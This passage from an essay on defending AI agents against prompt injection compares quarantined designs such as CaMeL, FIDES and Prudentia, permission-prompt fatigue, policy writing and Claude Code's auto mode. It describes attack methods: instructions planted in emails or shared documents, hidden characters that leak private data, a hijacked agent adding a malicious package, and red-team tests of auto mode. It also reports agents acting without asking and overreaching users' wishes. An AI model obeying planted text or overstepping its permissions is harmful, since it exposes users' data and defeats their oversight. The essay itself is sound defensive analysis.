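| FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 | 0.54 |
| Prudentia | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 | 0.09 |

If an agent completed 20 such tasks a day and its user took ten seconds over each approval, the user would spend about 148 seconds a day on approvals with the basic agent, 108 with FIDES and 19 with Prudentia. The bookkeeper's crossings on Qubes OS took 225 seconds in one hour.

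Kolluri and colleagues ran this test without human participants. They counted the actions that would have needed approval and assumed that the user would approve them. The count covers only completed tasks. In most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that failed the checks, and a real user would have been asked to approve some of those too.

The number of approvals also depends heavily on the model. With the older GPT-4o, Prudentia needed 23.8 approvals and completed 61% of the tasks, while FIDES needed 7.8 and completed 56%.

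Prudentia interrupts users less by using more computation. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, depending on the setting, compared with 0.4 to 1.1 cents for the basic agent with labels. The researchers hadn't tried to reduce these costs. Many people would gladly pay five cents to avoid an interruption.

In the browser test, Prudentia needed no approvals, while the basic agent averaged between 1 and 3.65 per task. The tasks were easy for a quarantined design because the agent only had to comment or upvote.

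Whether quarantine adds to the user's burden depends on how the user handles an agent's prompts now. Kolluri and colleagues compare quarantine with an agent that asks before every consequential action. A user who answers all those prompts would save time by switching, but one who has turned them off would have to answer a few again.

### What people do with frequent prompts

Debenedetti and colleagues, in a passage Willison quotes, acknowledge that CaMeL burdens users and that fatigue is a difficult problem. People who constantly have to approve things may start saying yes to everything. Willison adds that this can happen to careful people, and gives the example of Troy Hunt, a security researcher who fell for a phishing attack while tired from jet lag.

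Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, whose users already answer many permission prompts. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93% of Claude Code's prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. These rates alone don't prove that people approve without reading, because a careful reader would also approve 97% of the requests if 97% were harmless.

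Anthropic also commissioned a more direct test of attention, in which a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command came early in a session, but about 5% refused after 50 or more prompts.

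Anthropic used this result to justify a product change, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own projects. But even if people caught three times as many of these commands when their own files were at risk, they would still miss more than half.

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% skim them and 20.6% approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time, and the researchers think this figure is probably an underestimate.

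About 77% of respondents said they still look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 64% said they do so when a request is unexpected. Such selective checking is a sensible way to save effort, but it fails when a dangerous request looks routine.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports. In 31 of them, the permission prompt didn't give the user enough information. The paper gives the example of a request to run `python3 setup.py`, which seems ordinary even though the script may contain any code. In 80 of the reports, the agent acted without asking, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session.

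Earlier research on phones found that few people read or understood the permission screens they saw when installing an app. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that agents add another difficulty, because the requested action may not contain the information a user needs to judge it. An email to a stranger may be harmless unless the agent has just read a confidential file.

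Asking less often would solve only part of the problem, because Anthropic's testers missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in a session. Prompts also have to show people what they need to know. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most products with approval prompts display the raw command on a single line, and some only ask whether to allow the action.

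Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual requests. They may reject plans for reasons unrelated to safety, but a plan at least gives them something to judge.

A quarantined agent could give users more information in its prompts. Its labels record where each value came from and who may read it, and an attacker can't change the labels. Kolluri and colleagues expect prompts with this information to help, but they left designing them to future work.

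The third claim is false if it means that every crossing takes the user's attention, because most take only computation. But when a crossing does reach the user, it can do more harm than a few seconds' delay, because the protection is lost if they approve it without understanding it.

### A date, an address and a list of instructions

Some approvals exist only because the planner chose its steps badly, and better planning can remove those. Others depend on the task itself.

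Suppose the user asks an agent to put the date of a dental appointment from an email into their calendar. The planner can decide on all the steps before anything opens the email: read it, extract the date and create the entry. The quarantined model returns the date, and software checks that it is a date. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend strict formats like this because they leave little room for a planted instruction.

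When an agent adds a dentist appointment from an email to the user's own calendar, it sends no private data elsewhere, so a reasonable policy would not require the user's approval for the first appointment or the hundredth. A malicious email could still supply the wrong date, but an approval prompt would help only if the user checked the date with the dentist.

The task becomes riskier if the agent also copies the email's text into the entry, because text planted in the email could then reach the next agent that reads the calendar. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest letting a booking assistant see when the user is free but not the descriptions of events. If the entry invited other people, the policy would also have to check who they were.

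Suppose the user asks the agent to summarize their medical bills and send the summary to the claims address on an insurer's website. The steps are still fixed, but the address that receives the private data comes from a web page. As with the false address for Bob, a suitable policy in CaMeL or FIDES would stop the email until the user approves it, because the insurer isn't on the list of people who may read the bills.

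If the software remembers the answer, the next claim to the same insurer can go through without a prompt. The user then sees a prompt for every new recipient instead of every message. They could avoid that prompt by choosing the address from their contacts, much as people chose files in Polaris's powerbox, but then they would have to find the address themselves.

Kolluri and colleagues considered letting their agent ask for a general release of private data, but decided against it because the appropriateness of a release often depends on the situation. The user therefore has to approve individual messages that send private data to new places.

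Even an attentive user may approve a harmful message. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that an attacker can make an assistant hide private information in a reply, using characters the screen doesn't show. They add that checking a message is fairly easy on a desktop computer but may be much harder through a voice assistant.

Finally, suppose the user tells the agent to carry out the instructions in a document that several colleagues can edit. The document now has to choose the steps, and a quarantined design exists to prevent this. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state the principle strictly: once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with consequences. The agent could refuse the task, or try one of these:

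- It can read the document and ask before every consequential action. A list of ten jobs could then take ten approvals.
- It can ask the user to endorse the whole document. Kolluri and colleagues use the similar example of an email with ten jobs, which then takes one approval instead of ten. But if an attacker has added an eleventh job, the user has approved that as well.
- It can have the quarantined model match each job to a short menu of harmless actions, such as setting a reminder. Any job that isn't on the menu stays undone.

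With either kind of approval, safety depends on the user noticing a planted job. The menu keeps the safety guarantee, but the agent no longer carries out every instruction in the document.

Coding agents constantly meet this problem because a software library's documentation contains instructions for the reader. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider, a quarantined model reduces the documentation to a formal list of functions, for instance with names of at most 30 characters. The agent doesn't receive the explanations and examples, which are often the most useful part.

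They think asking the programmer to confirm sensitive actions would be burdensome and might not work. A hijacked agent could write code that depends on a malicious package, then wait for the programmer to install it.

Their other examples can be sorted in a similar way. The approvals here are estimates, since they depend on the policy:

| Task | What untrusted text decides | Likely approvals |
|---|---|---|
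| Move all tax-related PDFs into a folder | Yes or no for each file | None |
| Email this month's invoices to the accounts department | Yes or no for each file | None, if the department may read the files |
| Book the most suitable hotel in a city | Which hotel gets the booking | Probably one, before payment |
| Reply with the information a sender requests | Which private information leaves | One per reply to a new sender |

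Kolluri and colleagues' measurements fit this pattern. Prudentia could avoid all approvals on tasks where untrusted data didn't have to determine the steps. On tasks where it did, Prudentia reduced approvals by a factor of up to 2.5, but some remained.

The fourth claim is therefore false for the dental appointment. It is partly true for the insurance claim, where the burden shrinks as the software learns more addresses. It is true for the shared document, because no system can both let a stranger's text determine the steps and guarantee that it doesn't.

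### Who writes the policies

An agent can let the dental appointment through only if someone has written a policy that allows it. Most of the work policies require comes from writing them before the agent starts and revising them when the user gets new tools or colleagues, rather than from individual crossings.

Debenedetti and colleagues list this among CaMeL's weaknesses, because they expect users to specify and maintain the policies. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a simple version of that job. Participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's work, which included seven actions that went beyond the assigned tasks. The study compared three arrangements:

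- The user approved or denied every action.
- A model allowed some actions and referred the rest to the user.
- The user set four rules in advance, and software applied them.

Salerno and colleagues summarize the results from 113 participants. The users' rules blocked fewer unwanted actions than either alternative. People set most of their rules to "ask", which brought the prompts back, and most of the unwanted actions went ahead because a person had approved them.

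Developers could write the policies instead. Kolluri and colleagues think the two basic rules in FIDES, which restrict consequential actions and the release of data, are enough for most practical purposes. A developer then only has to decide which tools are consequential. For the browser test, they classified seven of twelve tools as consequential, including clicking and typing. Scrolling was among the other five.

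More detailed policies can express exceptions that these rules can't, but they are easier to get wrong. *SPA* (2026) points out that security then depends on every tool's policy being correct and complete. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments because any choice among the many possible ones would have been arbitrary, and the results would have depended on it.

A developer also doesn't know enough about each user. Software can read a document's sharing settings to see who may open it, but only the user, as on Qubes OS, can decide whether the friend's email about dinner and a contract is private. Good default policies could let users make such decisions less often, and Willison hopes for a version of CaMeL that combines good defaults with a clear interface.

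### Whether people would give up a quarantined agent

Many Claude Code users get rid of permission prompts. According to Anthropic, 25% of interactive sessions start with permission checks bypassed. About 62% of users have at some point bypassed the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. One person whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed said that having to click something every ten seconds defeated the point of working faster.

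Some of the sessions without checks probably run in virtual machines, where skipping prompts is more reasonable. Anthropic's figures also don't show whether these users felt safe from attack. The figures are good evidence that people dislike frequent prompts, but weak evidence about an agent that asks once every ten tasks.

Qubes OS is also harder to adopt than a quarantined agent needs to be. People have to hear about it, decide they need it, find a suitable computer and install it. A vendor can switch quarantine on for everyone who already uses its agent, including people who have never thought about prompt injection.

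Anthropic made a comparable change with a different defence in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, unless users had chosen another setting. In auto mode, a second model reviews risky actions in place of the user. Companies can also set the default for their employees, as Garner Health did for all 550 of its staff.

A quarantined agent would have to compete with products like auto mode, which isn't a quarantine because the main model still reads untrusted text. In a test on 10,000 actions from Anthropic's staff, auto mode blocked only 0.4% of the harmless ones. After a block, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and manual approvals return only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

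Auto mode also did well in a security test. Trajectory Labs, a company Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 prompt injections ten times each against three Claude models using it, and none succeeded. But the testers had optimized the attacks against an earlier model. In another test, an earlier version of the reviewer missed 17% of 52 real actions that went further than the user wanted.

Willison, in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, is suspicious of products that claim to stop 95% of attacks, which he considers a failing grade in web security. Against an attacker who keeps trying, a guarantee is better than a high success rate. But most users never knowingly face such an attacker, so they can't see the difference between the two defences. They do notice at once when an agent refuses to follow the instructions in a shared document.

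Vendors have reason to care about this, but so far they generally haven't adopted the stricter designs. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) compared research proposals with five commercial agents. The commercial agents mostly relied on asking the user, and often the only alternative was a model reviewer that gave users little or no control. Users can't easily fix this themselves. Willison notes that CaMeL and the design patterns are for developers and don't help end users who combine tools on their own.

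A default also doesn't stop users from switching to something else. Claude Code users can change the permission mode with a keyboard shortcut, while Qubes OS users who want to leave have to install another operating system and move all their files. If a quarantined agent refused too many tasks, its users could quickly switch to a less restricted agent, unless their employer prevented it.

Quarantine could also attract people who currently avoid agents for some of their work. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 58.9% said they would never give an agent access to email or other personal information. If a guarantee changed some of their minds, the boundary would let them use agents for work they now rule out. Salerno and colleagues didn't ask whether a guarantee would change people's answers.

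The fifth claim is plausible for tools that interrupt people often or refuse many tasks. It remains untested for quarantine itself, since no published study appears to have given ordinary users a quarantined agent and counted how many still used it months later.
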